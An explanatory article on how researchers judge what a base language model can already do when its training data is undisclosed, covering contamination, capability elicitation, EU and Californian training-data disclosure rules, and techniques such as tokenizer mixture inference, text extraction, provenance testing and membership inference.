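# How researchers infer what a base language model can already do when its training data is undisclosed

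## What is a base model, and what does it mean for it to have a skill?

A base model is a large language model that its developers have trained to predict text, usually trillions of words of it, but have not yet trained to follow instructions, hold a conversation or reason at length. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as base models. Researchers want to know what a base model can already do, partly to help explain where the finished product's abilities come from, and partly because some abilities may not appear until someone prompts or trains the model in the right way. Few developers publish their training text, which makes test results hard to interpret. A model that solves a problem may have the general skill, or its training text may have contained that very problem, or the model may only have had practice with the format. A model may also fail a problem despite having the skill.

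### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, and might split "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able". Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token, which add up to one. After "The cat sat on the", the token "mat" might get 30 per cent, "floor" 10 per cent and "of" almost nothing.

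During training, an algorithm compares these predictions with real text and nudges the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, also called weights) so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. No one has to label anything, since the text supplies its own answers. To write with the model, software picks a token, adds it to the end of the input and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is therefore a product of single steps:

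p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The software may always take the most probable token, which researchers call greedy decoding, or it may draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so that the same prompt can give different answers. Anyone with access to the probabilities can also compute how likely a particular answer is without sampling it.

Suppose someone types "What is 47 × 36?" A chat model answers 1,692. A base model might well continue with "What is 52 × 18? What is 63 × 27?", which is a sensible prediction because many web pages have worksheets where a question like that is followed by more questions. If the person instead types "12 × 11 = 132. 25 × 14 = 350. 47 × 36 =", the most likely continuation is a number, possibly the right one.

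### From pre-training to post-training

Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large and varied body of text called the pre-training corpus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes models processing billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

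Mid-training comes late in pre-training or directly after it. Developers keep the same training objective but change the text, usually to include more mathematics, code and question-answer pairs. The term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024 (*OctoThinker*, 2025) and has no agreed definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pre-training and post-training that uses less data than the first and more than the second, and keeps some general text in the mixture. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) emphasises its aims, which include better mathematics, coding and reasoning and the ability to handle longer inputs. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers typically raise the quality of the text while adjusting the learning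 rate, which controls the size of each update to the parameters. Annealing means lowering this rate towards the end of training.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from worked examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own attempts, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The reward may reflect human preferences. For mathematics and code, it often comes from an automatic checker, which might compare the model's final number with the correct answer. Training with this kind of reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Developers rely on it heavily to build models that reason at length. In that setting, researchers often call it RL, although the abbreviation also refers to reinforcement learning in general.

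### Why "base" has become a loose word

Many current base models are trained on more than the raw human writing that the name suggests, because developers have moved material they used to save for post-training into the earlier stages. The name fitted GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, reasonably well. *The Base Model is Dead* (Singh, 2026) puts web text at about 85 per cent of its training mixture. Singh, who leads pre-training at the developer Arcee AI, reads the report on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra as an example of the change, since the pre-training mix already includes question-and-answer and conversational examples. According to the announcement of Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, a model with 400 billion parameters, most "base" releases "have some instruction data baked in".

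Arcee AI released three saved states, or checkpoints, from that one training run. TrueBase was saved after 10 trillion tokens, before any instruction data and before annealing, and Arcee AI offers it to researchers who want to probe what pre-training alone produces. Base was saved at the end, after 17 trillion tokens. The model card for Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base* describes this checkpoint as including mid-training but preceding any instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. The third, Preview, has had light post-training and can chat. Together, these descriptions suggest that a model can learn from instruction data without going through a stage called instruction tuning.

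A base model's training data may also include text written by other models. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) states that over 8 trillion synthetic tokens were prepared for a 20-trillion-token mix, and that Trinity Large was trained on 17 trillion tokens from that mix. About 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens are web text that the data supplier produced by rephrasing. TrueBase comes only with a promise of "no instruction data", which is narrower than a promise of "no model-written text". In 2023, Microsoft had already trained phi-1.5 on roughly 27 billion tokens, of which only 6 billion tokens of filtered code were not synthetic, according to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023).

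Some developers instead exclude text written by other language models. According to Singh, Microsoft did this for MAI-Thinking-1 and also filtered such text out of web pages, although web text makes up only 15 per cent of the training mix. His descriptions of other companies' recipes are second-hand, and their data categories do not match exactly, so the percentages indicate only a rough trend. Even so, the Trinity checkpoints and phi-1.5 support his conclusion that readers can now infer less about a model's training from the names of its stages.

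If a current base model answers the bare question about 47 × 36, it may have learned to answer questions from question-answer pairs in its training text, and it may have learned the answer itself there too. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in training data. Large-scale rephrasing makes contamination harder to spot because a reworded problem no longer matches the original word for word.

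### Performance, capability and learnability

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does on a given occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky made the distinction famous in 1965. Performance can overstate or understate competence. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes by cheating and one who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. The paper criticizes researchers for applying the distinction to language models almost entirely in one direction, doubting the models' successes but taking their failures at face value.

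A failed test can also be misleading. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a base model may give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one even when it cannot answer in the format a test requires. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) goes further and suggests treating a model's probabilities as the measure of its competence and its responses to prompts as the measure of its performance. This works well for grammar, where the tester compares the probabilities of two sentences, but less well for arithmetic, because a model can give 1,692 a higher probability than 1,592 and still be very unlikely to write either.

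For base models it helps to split the question into performance, capability and learnability. Take 47 × 36 again.

Performance is what the model does by default. For example, a tester types only the question, lets the model continue once, and gets another worksheet question instead of an answer, so the model scores zero.

Capability is what someone can get the model to do. The tester might put solved examples in the prompt, or start a written calculation so that the model continues with 47 × 30 = 1,410, then 47 × 6 = 282, then the sum. The tester might also draw a hundred answers instead of one. Elicitation is any procedure meant to bring out a skill the model already has. If 1,692 now appears regularly, and other products come out right too, the earlier zero was due to the format of the test.

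Learnability is what the model could come to do with more training. Suppose that no prompt gets the model to answer 47 × 36 correctly, but it does so after training on 200 other solved multiplication problems. The examples may have taught it to multiply, or only to answer when it meets a question. Learnability alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, since a network with random weights could also learn to give correct products from enough examples. The useful evidence is how little training the model needs compared with a similar model that lacks the relevant background.

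Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, make a related distinction between making reachable behaviour more reliable and making new behaviour reachable. They define "reachable" by what a model can practically produce within a finite budget, because the softmax gives almost every sequence of tokens a probability above zero. Some behaviour appears under ordinary sampling, some is rare but appears when many answers are drawn, and some is behind a barrier, such as a chain of individually unlikely steps. Where a behaviour falls depends on the model, how tokens are chosen, how answers are judged and the computing budget, and Li and Liu give no single numerical threshold for reachability.

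### Naming the conditions

The claim "the model can multiply" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the task, the prompt, the number of attempts and the further training allowed.

The task matters because a model could answer 47 × 36 without having a general method for multiplication. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, few enough for a model to memorise every product. There are 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, so success on a random sample of those would be much better evidence of a general method. The prompt matters because it can contain the answer. If its solved examples include 47 × 36, a model can get the product right by copying it.

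The number of attempts needs a limit because each extra attempt is another chance to succeed by luck. A program that guesses four-digit numbers at random has a 63 per cent chance of hitting 1,692 at least once in 9,000 tries. Researchers often report the chance that at least one of a fixed number of attempts is correct, but that figure means little unless readers know how often guessing would succeed. Someone also has to pick out the correct attempt, which is hard without a way to check the answers.

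Further training needs the most careful description. Much post-training rewards good answers while penalising the model for drifting from the base model's probabilities. Li and Liu give the ideal result of such training:

q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here p₀ is the base model's probability for an answer, R is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to one. If R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.2, training multiplies the weight of correct answers by about 148. If the base model gave the correct answer, 1,692, a probability of 1 per cent, the trained model gives it about 60 per cent. If the base model gave it one in a billion, the trained model gives it about one in seven million, which is still too rare for a tester to see.

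A latent capability is a skill that a model does not show by default but does show under some stated prompt, number of attempts or amount of further training. Stating these conditions lets another researcher check the claim, as in "correct on 90 per cent of randomly chosen two-digit products, with four solved examples in the prompt, one attempt each and no further training". If the further training includes reinforcement learning, the same score is harder to attribute to the base model, because researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning only makes rare correct answers common or also adds skills the base model lacked.

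## Why is the training data unknown, and what does that leave undecided?

Outsiders could more easily tell whether a model had learned to multiply or had memorised the products if they could read its training text. Around 2020, they could sometimes read such text, or at least knew roughly what was in it.

### From a published table to a withheld recipe

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 contains a table of the model's training data. It has five rows: a filtered part of Common Crawl (a free archive of web pages), a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to, two collections of books, and English Wikipedia. For each, OpenAI gave the number of tokens, the share of the training mixture and the number of times the model went through the text. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, and 60 per cent of them came from a Common Crawl set of 410 billion, so the number of passes through that set was

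0.60 × 300 billion / 410 billion ≈ 0.44

GPT-3's training covered less than half of the Common Crawl set but went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times. Testers care about repetition because a model is much more likely to memorise a passage that appears many times during training.

OpenAI kept the training text private and did not say what the two book collections contained. In December 2020, EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, released the Pile, 825 gibibytes of text from 22 sources. Anyone could download it and search it for a test question.

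Leading developers soon stopped publishing even the table. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI did not describe how it had built its dataset, citing competition and safety. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) attributes the wider change to the race between developers, who wanted a competitive advantage and less legal liability.

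### Competition, lawsuits and the case for disclosure

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made the competition argument in court, where it is challenging a Californian disclosure law. It called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It later added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect, as Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports. There is something to this. A developer that learns which collection of mathematics problems a rival has bought can go and buy it too.

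Developers have less reason to advertise their legal worries, so the evidence is mostly circumstantial. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that copyright lawsuits have given developers an incentive to be opaque. In September 2026 a US federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal research tool on a competitor's summaries of court decisions. The court held that this was not fair use, the main American defence for copying without permission. Legal 500's *Third Circuit Ruling In AI Copyright Lawsuit Rejects Fair Use Defense* (2026) describes it as apparently the first federal appellate decision on the question. Most chatbot developers are in a better position than ROSS, which copied from a direct competitor, but listing their sources would still help potential plaintiffs identify copied work. One of the Pile's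 22 sources was Books3, a collection of pirated books that its host took down in 2023 after rightsholders complained.

Critics reply that the public needs this information anyway. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare the Californian law to an ingredient label. They point out that researchers found child sexual abuse material in a widely used image dataset only because they could look inside it. An ingredient label would not have been enough. The criticism that matters most for testing comes from a court brief against xAI, in which a group of AI researchers and two policy organisations argued that undisclosed training data can conceal "benchmark contamination", according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

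Blankvoort and colleagues also note that small open-source teams have published good summaries, so rich companies should be able to as well. This is a good answer to complaints about the workload but a weaker one to the competition argument, since teams that give their data away have no secret to lose.

### What the law makes developers publish

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires them to name large public datasets, describe their other sources, and list the top 10 per cent of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content (small companies can list fewer). Providers must also name any AI models on the market that generated synthetic training data for them. They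 report the size of the data by choosing one of three ranges. The duty took effect in August 2025 and enforcement began a year later, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, lists and grades these summaries. It had found 39 by early August 2026. By December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, along with 46 other models that AIAL believed needed a summary but that didn't appear to have one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek have each published at least one summary. OpenAI has one for GPT-5.6 Luna, but AIAL could find none for GPT-5.6 Sol. For transparency, AIAL gives the GPT-6 Astra summary a C+ and the Claude Opus 5 summary a C. It gives both a D+ for usefulness.

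These grades come from a group that campaigns for disclosure, but the omissions behind them are specific. When enforcement began, no provider had named the websites it crawled, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Most said they used Common Crawl but did not say which version. Common Crawl publishes dated snapshots, so an outsider who knew the version could at least check whether the snapshot included a page containing a test question.

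The size bands don't help much either. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compared 11 entries and found six in the top band, "more than 10 trillion tokens". These included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.5 and SmolLM3-3B, an open model with only three billion parameters. The middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so the largest corpus in it could be 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

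California's law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), has been in force since 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI systems available to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets covering twelve topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces from the court's decision:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
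- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, for which ranges are allowed
- the types of data points
- whether the data includes copyrighted, trademarked or patented material
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data
- whether it includes personal information
- whether it includes aggregate consumer information
- any cleaning or other processing, and its purpose
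- when the developer collected the data
- when the developer first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data generation

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all posted summaries of their training data. OpenAI's lists public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. This is too general to be of much use to a tester. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* suggests that the ease with which OpenAI and Anthropic complied undermines xAI's claim that disclosure would destroy trade secrets. It probably does, but the summaries are also too general for rivals to learn much from them.

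xAI sued in December 2025. It argues that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement while the case continues. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, which states have more freedom to regulate, and found xAI's account of its secrets too general. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position, according to Atkins's *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026), although one of them also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, Popular AI reports. The appeal only concerns whether xAI should get temporary relief, so a ruling would leave the underlying constitutional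 claims open.

### What full compliance would leave out

If a developer filled in both forms completely and honestly, a tester would learn, for example, that github.com was among the main domains and that the corpus contained more than 10 trillion tokens. But if a test's questions and answers were in a file on GitHub, the forms would look the same whether the developer had filtered that file out or had kept twenty copies and trained on each one three times.

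The European Commission states in its notice that it does not require providers to disclose individual works or the exact mix of sources, because it wanted to protect trade secrets. Its disclosure form also sorts data by source rather than by stage of training, so readers cannot tell which of the listed material was used to pre-train the base model and which was added later.

A few developers publish far more than any law requires. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, released its OLMo 3 models in November 2025 together with their corpus, Dolma 3. The release included a pool of about 9 trillion tokens, the mixture of about 6 trillion drawn from it for the main stage of pre-training, and the mixtures used in later stages. The Swiss AI Initiative, led by two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, released its Apertus models with the code for rebuilding their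 training data from public datasets. AIAL gives the Apertus summary an A and an A+, but the summary's answer to the size question puts the largest Apertus model in the same band as GPT-5.5. The Apertus team chose to release much more than the form required.

| What a tester would want to know | GPT-3 paper | EU summary | California summary | OLMo 3 release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main sources | Yes, though the book collections are vague | Large public datasets and top web domains | Sources or owners, in general terms | Yes |
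| Amount of text | Tokens per source | One of three bands | Ranges allowed | Tokens per source |
| Share of each source in the mixture | Yes | Not required | Not required | Yes |
| Number of passes through each source | Yes | Not required | Not required | Yes |
| Individual documents | No | Not required | Not required | Yes |

Open models are useful for studying how data affects skill, but they are much smaller than many of the models people want to understand. The largest OLMo 3 model has 32 billion parameters and the largest Apertus model has 70 billion, while Trinity Large has 400 billion. A larger model may memorise more from the same text, so a result from OLMo 3 may not hold for larger models.

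The legal summaries are useful to testers in one way, because both laws call for the dates when the developer collected its data. If collection ended in March 2026, the corpus cannot contain a question written that May, although it might contain a very similar older one. This inference works only if the summary gives a clear end date. AIAL complains that Anthropic wrote only that "some data was collected up to" a given date, which leaves open whether other data was collected later.

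### What developers do not know about their own data

Developers are in a far better position than anyone else because they can search their own corpora, but even they cannot list everything a model might have learned from that data.

The most obvious reason is that the data is too large for anyone to read. Ten trillion tokens is roughly 7.5 trillion words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute without a break about 57,000 years. Developers therefore rely on software, which can have bugs. Before training GPT-3, OpenAI tried to remove passages that overlapped with its tests, but a bug made the filter miss some of them. OpenAI reported that retraining the model would have cost too much.

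Even a filter that works as intended can miss contamination, because it usually looks for shared runs of words. Suppose a test includes the question, "A cinema has 36 rows of 47 seats. How many people can sit down?" and the training corpus contains the sentence, "A farmer plants 36 lines of trees with 47 in each, which makes 1,692 trees." The two share almost no wording, but someone who remembered the second would have the answer to the first. Researchers use the term "soft contamination" for training text that matches a test item in meaning but not in wording. The category has no sharp boundary. If the farmer had planted 35 lines of 48 trees, most people would call the sentence practice rather than contamination, and a developer who deleted every such sentence would leave the model with no multiplication problems to learn from.

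Developers who train on synthetic text cannot fully trace where its content came from by searching their own files. Suppose that company X asks company Y's model to write a million mathematics problems with solutions, and trains a new base model on them. X can read every problem, but it does not know what Y's model was trained on, so it cannot tell whether a given problem is new or a test question with the names changed. If Y's model had memorised a test, X's model might learn part of it even though X never downloaded the test. X could compare the problems with every test it knows about, but it could still miss paraphrased questions, and it could not check for tests it has never heard of. Under the EU rules X would have to name Y's model, but that does not help much if Y's own summary of its training data is as vague as most.

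Openly published training data can also include synthetic text. Hugging Face publishes the data behind SmolLM3-3B, for example, and its EU summary reports synthetic data, according to Maynard. When the data is public, outsiders can at least read the synthetic text. Apertus reports no synthetic data.

### One high score, several explanations

Suppose that two models each get 70 questions right on a 100-question test. Model A's training data contained none of the questions, and it can solve 70 per cent of questions of this kind. Model B's training data contained 50 of them. It recalls all 50 answers but solves only 20 of the other 50, or 40 per cent. On 100 new questions of the same kind and difficulty, A would get about 70 right and B about 40. Luck typically moves a score on a test of this length by about five points, so a gap of 30 would be easy to detect.

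To put this more generally, let *r* be the share of questions whose answers a model recalls and *g* the share of the remaining questions that it can solve:

score = r + (1 − r) × g

Model A has an r of 0 and a g of 0.7, while model B has an r of 0.5 and a g of 0.4. A model with an r of 0.7 and a g of 0 would also score 70 per cent, with no skill. A tester who has only the score has one equation with two unknowns, so 70 per cent is consistent with any level of skill from 0 to 0.7.

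Subtracting every test question that appeared in the corpus would lower a model's score too much, for two reasons. B recalled 50 answers but would have solved about 20 of those questions anyway, so recall raised its score by only 30 points. A model also forgets most of its training data, so *r* is the share of questions that the model retained, not the share that appeared in the corpus. Someone with a full copy of Dolma 3 could count the questions in it but would have to test the model to estimate how many it retained. For closed models, researchers look for signs of memorised test items in the model's behaviour or write new tests.

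A fresh test keeps a model from recalling answers, but the model can still benefit from practice in the format. A third model, C, might have been trained on a great many multiple-choice questions. C may have learned to reply with a single letter, which makes its score a better measure of what it knows about the subject. It may also have learned that the longest option is often correct and that options containing "always" are usually wrong, which makes its score a worse measure. Both habits would still raise C's score on new questions from the same authors in the same style.

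The tester could remove the answer options and ask for a written answer. If C's score then falls from 70 to 45, C may have been relying on shortcuts, or it may have had little practice at writing answers out. Changing the format in several ways would help distinguish these explanations, because a model with a general skill should still do well after most of the changes. Varying the problems in several ways would also help in mathematics, because a model that has learned one fixed routine for problems about rows of seats will cope with new numbers but may fail if the problem adds that a tenth of the seats are broken.

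### Low scores are ambiguous too

A base model that continues the worksheet instead of answering gets no marks, whether or not it can multiply. To allow for this, let *e* be the share of the questions a model could solve for which it actually gives the answer in a form that the marker accepts:

score = r + (1 − r) × g × e

This is simplified, because *e* may well be lower for harder questions, but it is enough to show the problem. Suppose two models recall nothing and both score 20 per cent. Model D can solve 80 per cent of the questions but gives an acceptable answer to only a quarter of those. Model E can solve 20 per cent and always gives an acceptable answer. A fresh test would not separate them, because both would score about 20 per cent again. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt might separate them, because D could rise towards 80 per cent while E stayed at 20. If neither improved,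 the tester still could not be sure D lacked the skill, since another prompt might have worked.

Knowing the corpus would also help researchers interpret low test scores. A low score on a question-and-answer test would be weak evidence that the skill was missing if the corpus contained hardly any questions followed by answers, and stronger evidence if it contained millions. Neither law requires developers to publish the number of such examples.

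Recall and poor expression can also occur together and partly offset each other in a test score. A model might recall the answers to 30 per cent of the questions and be able to solve 80 per cent of the rest, but give acceptable answers to only a quarter of those it can solve. It would then score 44 per cent. A tester who corrected only for contamination would conclude that the model could solve 20 per cent of new questions, when it could solve 80 per cent.

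## What can outsiders find out about a hidden corpus?

A trained model keeps traces of its training text, and outsiders can detect some of them. They can estimate how much of the text was code or French, recover some passages word for word, and sometimes show that one model descends from another. Testers usually want to know whether the corpus contained a particular test, which is much harder to establish.

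### Languages and code

Developers often publish the tokenizer of even a closed model, so that customers can count the tokens they pay for. They build the tokenizer from a large sample of text, usually by byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single bytes (roughly, single characters), finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often, joins it into a new token and repeats. It might join "t" and "h" first, and later "th" and "e". The tokenizer lists these merges in order, so the list shows which pair was the most common at every step.

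Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, worked out how to turn this list into percentages. Here is a made-up example with only English and Python code. In a million characters of English, "t" followed by "h" occurs 25,000 times and a double space 1,000 times. In a million characters of Python, the figures are 5,000 and 30,000. If the program merged the double space before "th", double spaces must have been at least as common in its text. With *a* as the share of code:

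30,000a + 1,000(1 − a) ≥ 5,000a + 25,000(1 − a)

So *a* is at least 0.49. A later step at which an English pair was more common than a code pair might give an upper limit. Real tokenizers have tens of thousands of merges, and each merged pair was more common than many others, so there are many such inequalities. Outsiders count pairs in their own samples of English and Python, which differ a little from the original text, so no mixture satisfies every inequality. Hayase and colleagues look for the mixture that comes closest.

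"Data Mixture Inference" tests a method for estimating the mix of text used to train a tokenizer. On tokenizers built from known mixtures of ten languages, the typical error was about 0.015 percentage points. It was about 1.3 points for mixtures of books, web pages, Wikipedia, academic papers and code, because English from different sources has much the same vocabulary. The paper estimates that the training text was 99 per cent English for GPT-2's tokenizer, 63 per cent code for GPT-3.5's, and 39 per cent in languages other than English for GPT-4o's.

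Estimates based on a tokenizer describe the text it was trained on, which may differ from the model's training data. Meta reported that 67 per cent of the original Llama's pre-training data came from Common Crawl and 4.5 per cent from books. For Llama's tokenizer, Hayase and colleagues estimated 11 per cent web text and 23 per cent books, and they suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different sample. Developers also reuse tokenizers. GPT-3 uses GPT-2's, so researchers can't learn from its merge list about the book collections that OpenAI added for GPT-3.

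A developer could make the method harder to use by publishing the vocabulary without the merge order, which contains information that the vocabulary lacks, as *Train It and Forget It* (2025) points out. But even the vocabulary can reveal particular sources. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the tokenizer to infer which datasets a developer used, and *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) finds that rare tokens provide most of the evidence. For example, if a vocabulary has a single token for an in-joke from one forum, the tokenizer's training text probably included that forum.

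Knowing the composition of a corpus helps researchers interpret test scores. A model whose corpus was half code, for example, has had plenty of practice reading programs. But estimates of the percentages can't show whether the corpus included the test itself, because a test of 1,000 questions with 100 tokens each would make up only one hundred-millionth of a 10-trillion-token corpus.

### Recovering text word for word

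Outsiders can sometimes show that a specific passage was in the corpus by getting the model to recite it. For example, they give the model the first half of a newspaper article and compare its continuation with the real second half. *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* (Liu, 2025) describes how The New York Times included such examples in its lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft.

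A long exact match is strong evidence that a text was in the training data because it is so unlikely to occur by chance. If a model that had never seen the article could guess each next token correctly half the time, which is generous for a passage with names and figures in it, its chance of getting 50 tokens in a row would be less than one in a quadrillion. This argument fails for predictable text, since a model can continue "Part I, Part II, Part III" with "Part IV" without having seen the document. Arbitrary details are therefore better evidence. If a model is given "A cinema has 36 rows" and supplies the 47 seats, the wording of the question and the answer, its training data almost certainly included the question or a close copy.

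Failing to extract a passage doesn't show that it was missing from the training data, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) gave 11 base models, whose training datasets they knew, the first 50 tokens of documents and measured how much of the next 50 the models reproduced. They report the result as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen dataset from the corpus scores higher than a randomly chosen one from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.73, but the two OLMo models scored 0.53 and 0.54, so recitation gave almost no sign of which datasets they had trained on.

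The result can also depend on how the software picks tokens. Greedy decoding may produce the passage when random sampling doesn't. Potts (2026), in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, notes that yes-or-no measures of memorisation count a near miss as a complete miss. A model may give the correct word a probability of 45 per cent, produce a different word early on, and then diverge from the passage. Developers can also train chat models to be less likely to recite text they still have memorised.

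### What counts as being in the corpus?

Even a complete copy of the corpus would not always show whether a text was in it. Liu and his colleagues trained a model, collected passages it could complete word for word, deleted those passages from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete up to 40 per cent of them. When the researchers also deleted text that shared short runs of tokens with the passages, the share fell to about 1 per cent. The new model could complete some of the deleted passages because the first filter had missed near-copies, and others because they were predictable.

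In another experiment they did the reverse. They took a recent news sentence that a model had not seen and made scrambled versions of it, randomly capitalizing letters and replacing some tokens with junk until no run of tokens matched the original. After a little fine-tuning on the scrambled versions, the model could complete the original sentence, even though a search for it in the training data would have found nothing.

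Developers usually count a question as part of the corpus if the two share a run of *n* tokens or characters, called an n-gram. Setting *n* to three tokens would count nearly every question ever written, while setting it to the length of the whole question would exclude one that differs by a comma. No useful value of *n* would detect the example of the farmer's 36 lines of trees.

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, counts copies and paraphrases of test items as contamination, along with the documents the items were based on and discussions of the test. All of these can raise a score, by different amounts. Liu advises choosing a definition that fits the purpose. In a copyright case, the wording matters. When researchers judge whether a model can multiply, they need to know whether it could have taken the answer from its training data, so paraphrases should count and a document that only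 shares a phrase with the question should not.

### Tracing a model to its parent

A company could fine-tune OLMo, whose corpus is public, and sell the result as its own closed model. If outsiders can prove that the model is based on OLMo, they learn most of what it was trained on without extracting any passages from it.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this using the order of the training data. Models retain recent text better than older text. Potts, a co-author, illustrates this with a passage inserted once during further training of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The model's loss on the passage dropped from 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 training steps, then rose to between 2.50 and 2.55 over the rest of the 200 steps he shows. A lower loss means the model gives the text a higher probability.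 A passage from late in training therefore tends to have a slightly higher probability than a similar one from early on.

The test goes as follows:

1. Take a random sample of passages from the parent model's corpus, with a record of when each one appeared in training.
2. Compute the probability that the suspected descendant gives to each passage.
3. Rank the passages by date and by probability, and measure the correlation between the two rankings.

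If the parent's developer shuffled the data before training, the order is random, and an unrelated model would favour the later passages only by chance. Researchers can then calculate a valid p-value, the chance of getting a correlation at least as strong as the observed one from an unrelated model. The effect on any one passage is tiny, but a large sample can reveal it. A correlation of only 0.02 over 100,000 passages would occur by chance less than once in a billion times.

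Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this test on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of OLMo and Pythia (a family of models that EleutherAI trained on the Pile). The p-value was at most one in 100 million in all but six cases. They also compared two Pythia models of the same size, trained separately on almost the same text in different orders. The order of one model's training data had almost no correlation with the other's probabilities, so the test detects whether one model was derived from another, not just whether they were trained on similar text.

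The test works only if the person running it knows the order in which the parent model saw its training data. Outsiders know this order for Pythia and OLMo, and a developer knows it for its own models, but nobody outside OpenAI could use the test to show that a model descends from GPT-5. A positive result also doesn't show what data the descendant's developer added to the parent's corpus. If a descendant of OLMo does much better than OLMo on a benchmark, the added data may have included that benchmark.

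### Was this text in the corpus?

Most hidden corpora have no known parent corpus, and most test questions can't be extracted from the model, so researchers have looked for subtler signs that a model has seen a text. Using such signs to tell whether a text was in the training data is called membership inference. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) studied it as a privacy problem, using records such as hospital discharges. Anyone who could tell that a person's record was used to train a model of hospital patients would know that the person had been in hospital.

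The simplest score for language models is the loss. For a text of *n* tokens it is

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token, and so on. Suppose the tokens of a five-token sentence get probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.02, 0.8 and 0.6. The loss is 1.09. If the model had memorised the sentence, it might give the third token a probability of 0.4, and the loss would fall to 0.49. The tester picks a threshold and counts every text with a loss below it as seen.

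A later score, Min-K%, uses only the least likely tokens. With K set to 20, the tester averages the logarithms of the lowest fifth of the probabilities. In the unseen sentence, that fifth is the single value 0.02, so the score is −3.9, compared with −0.9 for the memorised sentence. The score leaves out the other tokens because almost any text contains easy words like "of" and "the", which get high probabilities whether or not the model has seen the text, while an unseen text usually also contains a few tokens that get very low probabilities.

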